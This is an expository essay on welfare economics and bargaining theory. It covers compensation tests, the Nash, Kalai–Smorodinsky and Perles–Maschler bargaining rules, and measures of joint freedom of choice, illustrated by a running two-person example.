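The move from D to B passes both Kaldor's test and Hicks's, yet it takes Ana from 7, her best utility in the example, to 2, her worst. It passes because Ben could restore her to 7 and still gain, but if he doesn't, she stays at 2. Ian Little made this objection in 1950. He doubted that many people in England would say a change had increased the community's wealth if it made the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, but would not.

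One reply is that the gainers should actually compensate the losers. Ana and Ben then end up at (7, 3), which is a Pareto improvement on D's (7, 2) and needs no special test to approve it. HET Website notes that, in practice, people who have gained are unlikely to hand their gains over. Hicks also objected that almost any form of compensation, such as a rearrangement of taxes, affects production. He wanted economists to judge a reform and its compensation together, and he expected that this would often mean rejecting reforms with small gains. In the example, (7, 3) may not be attainable if the taxes needed to reach it would use up what Ben has to offer.

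In 1941 Hicks defended the rule differently, arguing that if a society follows it consistently, people who lose from one change may gain from later ones. Little answered that nothing guarantees they will. The defence is plausible if different people lose each time, but not if one group keeps losing.

Kaldor's own position was more modest, since he left politicians to decide whether to pay compensation. Hicks agreed in 1939 that no principle about when to pay it could be generally acceptable, because people's interests conflict. He also regretted that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that economic progress had left "a roll of victims". Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, likewise regards Kaldor's test as a test of economic efficiency. To avoid contradictions, he would calculate whether compensation is possible in an imaginary economy that can produce less than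 the real one.

This reading avoids Little's objection, but only by giving up the claim that changes that pass the test make society better. It also leaves distribution entirely to others. No redistribution between profiles on the same frontier can pass Kaldor's test, because the gainers would have to return everything they gained to compensate the losers. For example, a shift within A from (6, 2) to (3, 6) fails, and so does the shift back. Suzumura objects that the test judges changes against the actual distribution, which may itself be unjust. As Ng argues, questions about distribution require comparisons between people.

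### What later economists concluded

The New Palgrave calls all these criteria "fundamentally disappointing" for theorists who want a consistent and general method. Suzumura concludes that they failed to provide a sound successor to the older economics of summed utilities. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) connects their failure with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Samuelson had already written in 1947 that declining to compare people after doing the rest of the analysis was like pouring a glass of water and then refusing to drink it. Hicks went further in 1959 and renounced welfarism in economics. He complained that the textbook theory of monopoly left out security, freedom and equity, which he considered the main issues of principle.

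Applied economists continued to use a version of Kaldor's test in cost-benefit analysis, where they add up amounts of money instead of utilities. A gainer's compensating variation is the most they could pay after a change without being worse off than before. A loser's is negative, and its size is the payment that would make up for the loss. If the total is positive, the gainers seem able to compensate the losers. The New Palgrave explains that this reasoning is consistent if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same, but in general it is not. In 1974 Robin Boadway considered two efficient distributions of the same goods, with different prices in each. The total was positive for moving from one to the other and also for moving back, although neither move passes Kaldor's test. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1990 that this is the usual result when prices change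 and people substitute between goods.

The same difficulty affects national income, which was Samuelson's main subject in 1950. Suppose the goods people now consume are worth more at today's prices than the goods they consumed before. For one person, this is good evidence of a gain. If Ana could have afforded her old bundle but bought something else, she presumably prefers the new one.

The inference is weaker for a whole society. Suppose someone could have redistributed the old goods so that both Ana and Ben were better off than they are today. At today's prices, each person's share of those goods must cost more than they now spend, or they would have bought it. The old goods would therefore be worth more in total than the new ones. If the new goods are worth more, no such redistribution existed, and the change passes Hicks's test, provided that only goods already produced can be redistributed.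 But this result concerns only today's distribution. If the economy now produces more wine and less bread, every distribution that favours Ben may have become worse. Samuelson therefore denied that a higher value of national income shows that the utility frontier has moved outwards. Requiring the value to be higher at both the old and the new prices doesn't solve the problem either, since Gorman found that this criterion is also intransitive.

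Samuelson showed in 1956 that if a society always distributes its total consumption in the way that best serves its social objective, the value of that objective depends only on the totals. In *Beyond GDP*, Fleurbaey (2008) considers this condition unrealistic, because it requires that governments can redistribute wealth at will and that the existing distribution is already optimal. Without those assumptions, social welfare can rise while total consumption falls. Fleurbaey adds that even when the comparison of values is conclusive, it indicates only the direction of the change, not its size. It also cannot be used across different populations, such as those of two countries.

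Some economists instead split social welfare into a term for total consumption and a term for its distribution. Fleurbaey considers the total useful if they publish both terms, but he warns against reading much into the total alone. One can often describe a catastrophe as an even greater catastrophe partly offset by a gain, so a rise in total consumption doesn't show that social welfare has improved.

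## Rules that pick one outcome from the joint set

Samuelson's criterion avoids comparing Ana's utility with Ben's, but it leaves many situations unranked. Bargaining theorists often avoid the comparison too, yet they still get an answer because their question is narrower. They ask which profile people should settle on, given one joint feasible set and what happens if they fail to agree.

A bargaining rule takes a utility-possibility set *S* and a fallback point *d*, which lists what each person gets without an agreement, and returns one profile in *S* (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). It can therefore serve as a social objective whose inputs are the whole joint set and a fallback.

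Suppose Ana and Ben share one car, which stays in the garage if they disagree. Their fallback is (0, 0). They can go to town together for (2, 3) or to the coast together for (3, 1). For each of their other profiles, one of these trips is at least as good for both of them. They can also draw lots. If their utilities are VNM utilities, going to town with probability 2/3 and to the coast with probability 1/3 gives each of them an expected utility of 7/3. Lotteries like this fill in the straight line from (2, 3) to (3, 1), which is the frontier of their set.

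### The Nash rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who know each other's tastes and are equally skilled at bargaining. His rule considers only profiles that leave nobody below the fallback, and among these it selects the one with the largest product of gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The product is 6 in town, 3 at the coast and between 3 and 6 for every lottery over the two, so Ana and Ben go to town.

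Maximizing the sum gives the same answer in this case, but not in Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack barter small goods. In Nash's solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56.

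Four conditions single out this rule:

- Pareto optimality: no feasible profile beats the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set and the fallback unchanged, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: a new zero or unit for one person's utility changes the numbers but not the outcome.
- Contraction independence: if some profiles become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the choice stays the same.

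The car example shows how the proof works. Divide Ana's utilities by 2 and Ben's by 3, so that the trip to town becomes (1, 1). The trip to the coast becomes (1.5, 0.33), which adds up to less than 2. No point in the rescaled set can add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1, which is the largest product in the set. The whole set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set bounded by the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). Contraction independence then gives the same choice in the smaller set, and scale invariance lets us return to the original units.

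In the proof, the trip to town maximises *u*₁/2 + *u*₂/3, so the Nash rule picks the same point as Harsanyi's weighted sum would with weights of 1/2 and 1/3. But Harsanyi uses the same weights for every choice a society faces, whereas these weights depend on the set and the fallback.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Suppose a café opens at the coast and raises Ben's utility there from 1 to 2.5. The product for the coast is now 7.5, so the Nash rule selects the coast instead of town. Ben's utility falls from 3 to 2.5 because the coast has become better for him.

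In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) avoided this by replacing contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that if the set grows and the most that everyone else could get stays the same, the remaining person must not lose. Their rule uses each person's aspiration, the most they could get without pushing anyone below the fallback. It picks the last feasible point on the straight line from the fallback to the point where everyone gets their aspiration. Each person then gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

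Before the café opens, Ana's and Ben's aspirations are both 3. The line meets the frontier at (7/3, 7/3), so they go to town with probability 2/3 and to the coast otherwise. The café moves the solution to (8/3, 8/3), so both gain.

Kıbrıs proves that no other rule for two people satisfies individual monotonicity together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Rescaling utilities so that both aspirations are 1 puts the proposed solution at a point where both people get the same. The smaller set spanned by this point, the fallback, (1, 0) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so any rule meeting the conditions picks the proposed point there. Enlarging this set to the original one leaves both aspirations unchanged, so by individual monotonicity neither person may lose, and neither can gain without the other losing because the proposed point is Pareto optimal.

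The rule depends on aspirations that people may be unable to fulfill. Suppose that, before the café opens, Ana gets the chance of a trip worth 6 to her and nothing to Ben. Her aspiration doubles, the solution moves to (3.6, 1.8), and Ben drops from 7/3 to 1.8. Individual monotonicity doesn't rule out this loss, because the change affects Ana's aspiration. The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai studied in 1977, prevents it by giving everyone the same gain over the fallback, as large as the set allows, so nobody loses when the set grows. But equal gains are meaningful only if we can compare Ana's units of utility with Ben's.

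### Changing one person's units

Tripling all of Ana's utilities in the original car example changes neither her tastes nor what the couple can do.

| Rule | Original units | Ana's utilities tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | town | town |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | town 2/3, coast 1/3 | town 2/3, coast 1/3 |
| Highest sum | town, 5 to 4 | coast, 10 to 9 |

Tripling Ana's utilities triples the product for every profile, so the same profile still has the largest product. It also triples her gain and her largest possible gain, so the ratio between them, which Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule equalises across members, stays the same. In a sum, only Ana's term triples, so a different profile may have the largest sum.

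Kıbrıs gives an example in which a country negotiates with the European Union, which it wants to join, over the tariff it will charge on European imports. A tariff *t* between 0 and 1 is worth 1 − *t* to the Union and *t* to the country, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff at 1/2, while every tariff gives the same sum of utilities. If we double the Union's utilities, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose 1/2, but the egalitarian rule chooses 2/3, which is worse for the Union. The sum is now highest at a tariff of 0, the Union's best outcome.

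Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sees two views of utility behind these results. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, utility numbers represent only each person's own preferences over lotteries, while under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Someone who shares Robbins's doubts about comparing people's utilities therefore has a reason to want scale invariance, but a utilitarian who thinks Ana really gains three times as much will think it discards information.

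### Settling two issues together

People who bargain usually have more than one thing to settle. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* gives the example of international trade and environmental negotiations, which governments often link. Linking issues can make one person better off without making anyone else worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben must decide who gets a desk, worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and who gets a television, worth 4 to each. If they toss a coin for each item, Ana's expected utility is 4 and Ben's is 2.5. If Ana takes the desk and Ben takes the television, each gets 4.

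For two issues *S* and *T* with fallbacks of (0, 0), the joint set *S* + *T* contains every total that people can get by combining an outcome of one with an outcome of the other. This assumes that the issues are independent, so that any outcome of one can go with any outcome of the other, and that each person's utilities for them add up. A rule *F* is superadditive over issues if

*F*(*S* + *T*) ≥ *F*(*S*) + *F*(*T*)

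for every person. Nobody then gets less from settling the issues together than from settling them apart. (The parts here are issues facing the same people, not people who join forces.)

Without this property, people can disagree about the agenda before they discuss the issues. Let *S* be a concert ticket that Ana and Ben can allocate by lottery and that is worth 1 to each of them. Its frontier is the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Let *T* be a broadband connection that needs both their signatures and is worth 10 to Ana, who works from home, and 1 to Ben. Either of them can forgo some of the benefit, so *T* is a rectangle with its corner at (10, 1). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the following results.

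| Rule | Ticket | Broadband | Total when settled apart | Settled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.5, 0.5) | (10, 1) | (10.5, 1.5) | (10, 2) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.5, 0.5) | (10, 1) | (10.5, 1.5) | (10.15, 1.85) |

If Ana and Ben settle the issues together, they get the broadband and still have to allocate the ticket, so the frontier runs from (10, 2) to (11, 1). Under the Nash rule Ben gets the ticket, because 10 × 2 is greater than 11 × 1. The ticket doubles Ben's gain from the broadband but would add only a tenth to Ana's. Ana ends up with 0.5 less than if they had settled the issues separately. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the aspirations are 11 and 2. The line from (0, 0) to (11, 2) meets the frontier at (132/13, 24/13), which leaves Ana with about 0.35 less than separate settlements would. She will therefore want separate talks, and Ben will want a single package.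 If the issues also included the desk and the television, her resistance to a package could prevent a trade that would benefit them both.

Under scale invariance, comparing Ana's 10 with Ben's 1 is meaningless, so we can't argue that Ben should have the ticket because Ana does so well out of the broadband. The Nash rule would still give him the ticket if we divided all Ana's utilities by 10.

The loss also depends on the procedure. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* considers people who negotiate issues one at a time but carry out nothing until all are settled. It proves that the Nash rule is the only one that gives the same result as negotiating everything at once and also satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a monotonicity condition for each issue. Ana's objection to the package has force when the alternative is to sign up for broadband today, whatever happens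 to the ticket.

### The Perles–Maschler rule

In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, Perles and Maschler (1981) looked for a rule under which two people who can put off an agreement would always be willing to agree at once. The Nash rule does not guarantee this. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether Ana and Ben face the ticket problem or the broadband problem. If they wait and then apply the Nash rule, they can expect the average of (0.5, 0.5) and (10, 1), which is (5.25, 0.75). If they agree today on what to do in each case, the Nash rule gives them (5, 1), so Ana prefers to wait while Ben prefers to agree now.

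*Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 1994) describes its solution as the place where two moving points meet. The points start at opposite ends of the frontier, one at Ana's favourite outcome and the other at Ben's, and move towards each other. Their speeds vary, but the rate at which Ana's utility changes, multiplied by the rate at which Ben's changes, has the same constant size for both points. In symbols, the solution is the point at which the integral of √(−*du*₁*du*₂) along the frontier is the same on both sides.

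A point takes √(*ab*) units of time to cross a straight stretch where one person gains *a* and the other loses *b*. We can use this to settle the desk and the television together. The frontier runs from Ben's favourite outcome, (0, 5), to (4, 4) as Ana gets the desk, and then to (8, 0) as she gets the television too. The desk stretch takes √(4 × 1) = 2 and the television stretch takes √(4 × 4) = 4. The total is 6, so the points meet after 3 units of time, a quarter of the way along the television stretch, at (5, 3). Ana gets the desk and a one-in-four chance of the television. Both do better than the (4, 2.5) they would get by settling the items separately.

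Tripling Ana's utilities multiplies every crossing time by √3, so the meeting point stays at the same outcome. Combining issues doesn't change the crossing time of any stretch. The frontier of the combined set consists of the sloping stretches of the separate frontiers, rearranged in order of steepness, so the total crossing time is the sum of the separate times.

The rule resolves the dispute over the ticket. Horizontal and vertical stretches take no time because only one person's utility changes along them. In the combined problem, only the stretch from (10, 2) to (11, 1) counts, and the points meet halfway along it, at (10.5, 1.5). Ana and Ben get the same result by settling the issues separately. Any superadditive rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must also give this result, because those conditions fix (0.5, 0.5) for the ticket and (10, 1) for the broadband, and no feasible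 profile improves on their sum.

*The Maschler-Perles solution* (Rosenmüller, 2003) identifies this as the only superadditive solution for two people with the usual invariance properties. But the condition on the speeds is hard to defend except by its results. Perles and Maschler themselves conceded that it had no easy intuitive meaning, according to Calvo and Gutiérrez, who offer another interpretation in which both people make gradual concessions. At every moment, the ratio of what each person is offered to what they give up is the same for Ana and Ben.

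The rule also violates contraction independence. Suppose the concert organisers limit Ana to at most a half chance of the ticket. She and Ben could still toss a coin for it, and the Nash rule still picks that outcome. But the frontier now runs only from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), and the Perles–Maschler rule picks its midpoint, (0.25, 0.75). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (1/3, 2/3). Both rules reduce Ana's chance to below a half, even though the limit removes only outcomes that neither rule would have picked.

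### Three people

The construction relies on a frontier with two ends, so it has no obvious counterpart for three people. Perles (1982), in *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games*, proved that no rule for three people satisfies all of Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and superadditivity over issues. This holds even in games where any departure from the fallback needs everyone's consent.

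Any three of the four conditions are compatible, however, and it is instructive to see what each one costs.

| Condition given up | A rule that satisfies the other three |
|---|---|
| Superadditivity | the Nash rule |
| Symmetry | a fixed order, in which each person in turn narrows the set to the outcomes they like best |
| Pareto optimality | the same procedure, with the order drawn by lot |
| Scale invariance | the highest sum, with a suitable way to break ties |

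The fixed-order procedure is superadditive because the first person's best result for two independent issues is the sum of their best results for each, and the same then holds for the next person. Drawing the order by lot makes the procedure fair in advance, but it can be wasteful. If two people's favourite outcomes give them utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the draw gives them expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), even when a compromise that gives (0.8, 0.8) is available.

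Later authors kept as much of the two-person solution as they could. Calvo and Gutiérrez found that the Perles–Maschler path consists of infinitely small steps that each follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They extended that procedure to any number of people, but the result is not superadditive. *A superadditive solution for cephoidal bargaining problems* (Pallaschke and Rosenmüller, 2007) generalises the solution to a class of many-sided shapes and keeps superadditivity for some of them. *Bargaining Solutions via Surface Measures* (Rosenmüller, 2021) extends it to sets with smooth frontiers. The impossibility still holds, so a society of more than two people has to give up one of the other conditions if its members are never to lose by combining issues.

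### Agreeing before the uncertainty resolves

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied what happens if one gives up scale invariance. Suppose people will face *S* with probability *p* and *T* otherwise. By his linearity condition, agreeing now must give everyone the same expected utility as waiting:

*F*(*pS* + (1 − *p*)*T*) = *pF*(*S*) + (1 − *p*)*F*(*T*).

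Myerson proved that a Pareto-optimal rule with this property must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights for every problem.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ana and Ben have to allocate the desk or the television. If they plan to give each person an equal chance of getting whichever item is selected, their expected utilities are (2, 1.25). If they instead plan to give Ana the desk or Ben the television, their expected utilities are (2, 2), which is better for Ben and no worse for Ana. This improvement is possible because raising Ben's utility by 1 lowers Ana's by 4 when they allocate the desk, but only by 1 when they allocate the television. For the separate choices to remain efficient when people plan ahead, the same rate of exchange between Ana's utility and Ben's has to fit all of them, which means giving each person's utility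 a fixed weight.

Myerson also considered a weaker condition, concavity, which replaces the equals sign with "at least", so people may gain by agreeing early but never lose. He proved that any rule satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and contraction independence must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity for a simple reason. If everyone gains equally in *S* and equally in *T*, the average of the two outcomes is feasible in advance and also gives equal gains, so the best equal gain available in advance is at least as large as that average. The Perles–Maschler rule also satisfies concavity, but it violates contraction independence, so the theorem does not apply to it.

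This route to the weighted sum differs from Harsanyi's because it starts with a rule for choosing from sets instead of a ranking of lotteries. But it leaves the source of the weights open. Baris (2012), in *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*, tries to avoid comparing people by requiring linearity only between problems in which everyone's aspirations are the same. Together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment of people, this condition leads to the rule that Dhillon studied, which rescales utilities before adding them. This does not help Ana with the ticket and the broadband, because her aspirations there are 1 and 10 and the weaker condition does not apply. When the issues are settled together, Baris's rule gives the ticket to Ben, as the Nash rule does.

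### Bargaining power or justice?

All the rules except the highest sum use the fallback, and this makes them questionable as accounts of what a society should do. Suppose Ana has a bus pass that would take her to town if she and Ben disagreed, and Ben has none. The fallback becomes (2, 0). The couple will never use the pass, since they have a car, yet the Nash rule now sends them to the coast with probability 3/4, which gives (2.75, 1.5), and Ben gets half of what he had before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (2.6, 1.8). Ana gains because she now has less to lose from disagreement. The calculation would be the same if she had stolen the pass from Ben.

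Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. In the tariff example, suppose the country becomes more averse to risk, so that a tariff of *t* is worth √*t* to it. The Nash rule then lowers the tariff from 1/2 to 1/3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers it to about 0.38. This is believable as a prediction, since a country that fears a breakdown of the talks will settle for less, but that fear is a poor reason for a judge to award it less.

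One reply is that the rules were meant only as predictions. Nash asked how much satisfaction each person should expect from the situation, and he justified symmetry by equal bargaining skill, although he also wrote of "fair bargains". Later results support the predictive reading. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two people take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as the players become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. Self-interested people can therefore come close to the division that maximizes the product of their gains without caring about fairness. On this reading, the objection is correct, but it applies only to using the theory as a social objective.

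Others treat a bargaining rule as advice to an arbitrator, an interpretation Kıbrıs also describes. The arbitrator can ignore advantages in skill, as symmetry requires, and can replace the actual fallback with a morally acceptable one. For example, an arbitrator who thinks the bus pass is irrelevant can use (0, 0) and send Ana and Ben to town. This answers the complaint about threats, but the arbitrator then needs a theory of what each person is entitled to before bargaining starts, which the rule cannot provide. A better fallback also doesn't remove the penalty for being cautious.

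Baris suggests judging rules as if one didn't know which position one would have. If Ana and Ben each had an even chance of being the one with Ana's tastes and bus pass, the Nash rule would give each of them an expected utility of (2.75 + 1.5)/2 = 2.125. A rule that always sent them to town would give each 2.5, so both would choose it, and the bus pass would no longer affect the outcome. But the calculation averages Ana's utility with Ben's, so it needs a common scale. Baris argues that rescaling by aspirations provides one without comparing people, but this has the same problem as Dhillon's rule, under which Ben's urgent trip to hospital counts for no more than Ana's mild preference for the coast.

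Every rule in this family must give the same solution to two disputes with the same utility-possibility set and the same fallback, however different they are otherwise. Kıbrıs mentions John Roemer's criticism of this feature. An arbitrator following such a rule would treat a quarrel over a day trip and a quarrel over medicine alike if the numbers matched. The utilities don't show which options people have, whose property is at stake or how the fallback arose, and a judge would normally want to know all three.

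## Measuring the size of the joint set

Two of Ana and Ben's joint trips can give them the same utilities and still be different ways to spend a Saturday. Some writers on freedom care about that difference and start from the options themselves. They think it is better, other things being equal, for people to be able to do more things, whatever they choose.

*Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of ways to rank menus, traces several reasons for this view to John Stuart Mill and Robert Nozick. Mill thought that making choices develops a person's faculties and that free choice keeps a society diverse. Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan. Suppes gives a more practical reason in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*. He is deeply sceptical of utility functions that cover everything, though a rich enough one could in principle include the value of future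 freedom. He thinks it is often reasonable to maximise later freedom of choice instead of current expected utility.

### Counting one person's options

The first axiomatic work on freedom of choice that the survey knows of is by Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*. One of their axioms, the principle of no choice, treats all menus with a single option as equal, because none of them offers any choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, arrived at the same axiom without knowing the earlier work, and they combined it with two others:

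- No choice: any two menus with one option each offer equal freedom.
- Expansion: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Common additions: adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank.

They proved that a transitive ranking can satisfy all three axioms only if it ranks menus by the number of options.

To see how the proof works, suppose Ana's possible destinations are home, town, the coast and the lake. Having only home is as good as having only the coast, so adding town to both shows that {home, town} is as good as {coast, town}. Having only town is as good as having only the lake, so adding the coast to both shows that {coast, town} is as good as {coast, lake}. So {home, town} is as good as {coast, lake}, although they have no destination in common. The same reasoning shows that all menus of the same size are equally good. By the expansion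 axiom, {town, coast} is better than {town}, so adding home to both shows that {home, town, coast} is better than {home, town}, and therefore better than every other menu of two.

The theorem ranks menus but does not set a scale. Menus of one, two and three options could be scored 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100, and either set of scores would represent the ranking. The philosopher Hillel Steiner had proposed an index with a definite scale. It is the share of actions on a fixed list that a person is free to perform, so Ana scores 3/4 if she can reach three of the four destinations.

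### From options to profiles

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is about one person's menu, but its proof works for any finite collection of alternatives. We can therefore apply it to outcome profiles and rank joint feasible sets by how many profiles they contain. But the axioms need a new defence. According to the survey, this literature usually assumes that a person can have any option on the menu by choosing it. If Ana and Ben each have a car, neither can choose a profile alone, so the count measures what they could do if they agreed.

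If Ana has *m* options, Ben has *n*, and their options are independent, together they have *mn* profiles. The product *mn* minus the sum *m* + *n* is (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1, which is zero or more if both people have at least two options, so in that case the raw count is superadditive over people. It is not superadditive if Ben has only one option, because together they then have *m* profiles, while their separate counts add up to *m* + 1.

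The excess grows quickly with the number of people. Ten people with three independent options each have 59,049 profiles, while their separate counts add up to 30. But the excess exists even if these people have never met. If Ana lives in Leeds and one of the others lives in Lima, the pair has nine profiles while their separate counts add up to six, although neither can do anything new because we counted them together.

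This makes it doubtful that the gain is real. The six are individual options and the nine are combinations of them, so the difference doesn't measure a benefit. The raw count also makes the value of Ana's options depend on whom we include. A fourth destination for her adds three profiles to the pair but 19,683 to the group of ten. Someone could answer, in Mill's spirit, that a society of ten can turn out in more ways than a society of two. That matters if people care how their lives combine, as they would in a town that needs both a baker and a doctor. It is hard to see why it would matter for strangers who don't affect each other.

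### Why additivity leads to the logarithm

Suppose we want a value *f*(*N*) that depends only on the number of profiles *N*. To avoid creating value by grouping strangers together, we can require that it is additive over people with independent options:

*f*(*mn*) = *f*(*m*) + *f*(*n*).

If we also require that more profiles are never worse, the value must be a multiple of the logarithm of *N*.

Ten people with three options each have 59,049 joint profiles. That is between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so the group must be worth at least as much as 15 people with two options each, and at most as much as 16. By additivity, one person with three options is worth between 1.5 and 1.6 times as much as one person with two. Larger groups narrow this range further, and the only ratio that fits groups of every size is log₂ 3, or about 1.585. The same argument gives log₂ n for a person with n options.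 If a choice between two options is worth 1, the unit is the bit.

Without the requirement that more is never worse, *f* could be the number of prime factors of *N*, which is also additive but gives four profiles a score of 2 and five profiles a score of 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive the logarithm in their measure of individual power from an equation of the same form. But their equation combines parts of one person's situation, so applying it to separate people goes beyond their argument.

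With two cars, Ana and Ben have log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, on the logarithmic scale, and each contributes about 1.58. A fourth destination for Ana adds log₂ (4/3), or about 0.42 bits, whether she is grouped with one stranger or nine. Doubling either person's options adds one bit, however many options that person already has. When people's options are independent, the joint score is the sum of their individual scores, so the joint set adds information only when options depend on each other, as they do with the shared car.

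### Raw counts and bits under risk

The logarithm rises with the count, so the two scales rank joint sets in the same order when the available set is known. They can rank gambles differently. Suppose one policy gives three of four neighbours a choice between two options and leaves the fourth with only one, so that together they have 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 profiles. Another policy has an even chance of giving all four neighbours the choice and an even chance of giving it to nobody.

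| | Profiles | Expected count | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours have a choice for sure | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| All four or none, with even odds | 16 or 1 | 8.5 | 2 |

The gamble ranks higher by raw count, but the sure policy ranks higher by logarithm. In this example, the logarithm in bits equals the number of neighbours who have a choice.

The expected raw count is higher under the gamble for a group of any size. With *n* people, the sure policy leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ profiles and the gamble has an expected count of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + ½. So in a city of a million people, someone who maximised the expected count would accept an even chance that everybody loses their choice to avoid a certain loss for one person.

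Additivity alone doesn't settle how to treat risk. One could describe sets in bits and still average the number of profiles when the set is uncertain. The coin tosses from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem give a reason to average bits instead. Suppose an all-or-nothing toss gives both Ana and Ben a choice between two options on heads, and gives neither of them a choice on tails. A one-each toss gives the choice to Ana on heads and to Ben on tails. Each of them has an even chance of getting a choice from either toss. If only each person's own chances matter, the tosses are equally good, and anyone who maximises the expected value of *f* must accept that

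½*f*(4) + ½*f*(1) = ½*f*(2) + ½*f*(2).

Repeating this with *m* and *n* options, and setting *f*(1) to 0, again gives *f*(*mn*) = *f*(*m*) + *f*(*n*), and therefore the logarithm. The all-or-nothing toss ranks higher by the raw count, 2.5 to 2. An egalitarian may also prefer that toss, as with Harsanyi's tosses, and so reject the expected number of bits as a measure without having to accept the expected number of profiles.

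### Goals that people may fail to attain

So far each profile has been either feasible or not, but real plans can fail. We can generalise the count by giving every combination of goals a score between 0 and 1, namely the probability that everyone attains their goal when these are the goals they pursue. For two people this gives

*K* = Σ Pr(Ana attains *g* and Ben attains *h*),

where the sum runs over every goal *g* that Ana might have and every goal *h* that Ben might have. If success is always either certain or impossible, *K* is the number of joint goals they can attain.

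Suppose Ana and Ben have old cars. Ana is certain to succeed if she wants to stay home, and she has a 0.9 chance of reaching town and a 0.8 chance of reaching the coast. Ben's chances are 1, 0.9 and 0.5. If the two cars break down independently, the probability that both people succeed is the product of their individual probabilities. Adding the nine products gives

*K* = (1 + 0.9 + 0.8) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.5) = 2.7 × 2.4 = 6.48.

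The sum is the product of a factor for Ana and a factor for Ben, because each of Ana's probabilities appears once with each of Ben's. Its logarithm is therefore about 1.43 bits from Ana plus 1.26 bits from Ben.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a Bayesian reading of a sum of this kind for one person. The sum divided by the number of goals is the probability that the person succeeds if all the goals are equally likely. Likewise, if someone drew a goal at random for each member of the couple, both would succeed with probability 6.48/9 = 0.72.

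The factorisation requires people's luck to be independent, as well as their options. Suppose the cars are reliable, but neither Ana nor Ben can travel in a storm, which has probability ½. Each has an individual sum of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. If their routes have independent storms, *K* is 2 × 2 = 4. If the same storm threatens both routes, *K* is 5, because whenever one of them can travel, the other can too. *K* is therefore higher when luck is shared, as the raw count was in the all-or-nothing toss. Taking the logarithm of *K* doesn't remove this difference, because *K* is already an average over the weather. If Ana and Ben know about the storms before they choose their goals, one can instead average the number of bits, which gives 1.58 in both cases.

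A plain sum also gives four goals that each have an even chance of success the same value as two certain goals. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can choose between two certain outcomes more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses, so they raise each measure of attainment to a power greater than 1 before adding. If we square the probabilities, the four uncertain goals add up to 1 and the two certain goals to 2. The same change to *K* would not affect the factorisation, because the square of a product is the product of the squares.

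### Two existing measures

A measure close to *K* appears in *Agency*, an undated, self-published essay. The essay first scores each commuter's agency separately, by the roads open to them and eventually by the goals they can achieve. It then replaces these separate scores with one for the whole society because of cases like the last parking space, where one driver's chance of success depends on whether another driver wants the space too. For each combination of goals, one per person, it assumes that everyone chooses a strategy that maximises their own chance of success given what the others do, which is a Nash equilibrium. It multiplies the individuals' chances at that equilibrium and adds the products for all combinations.

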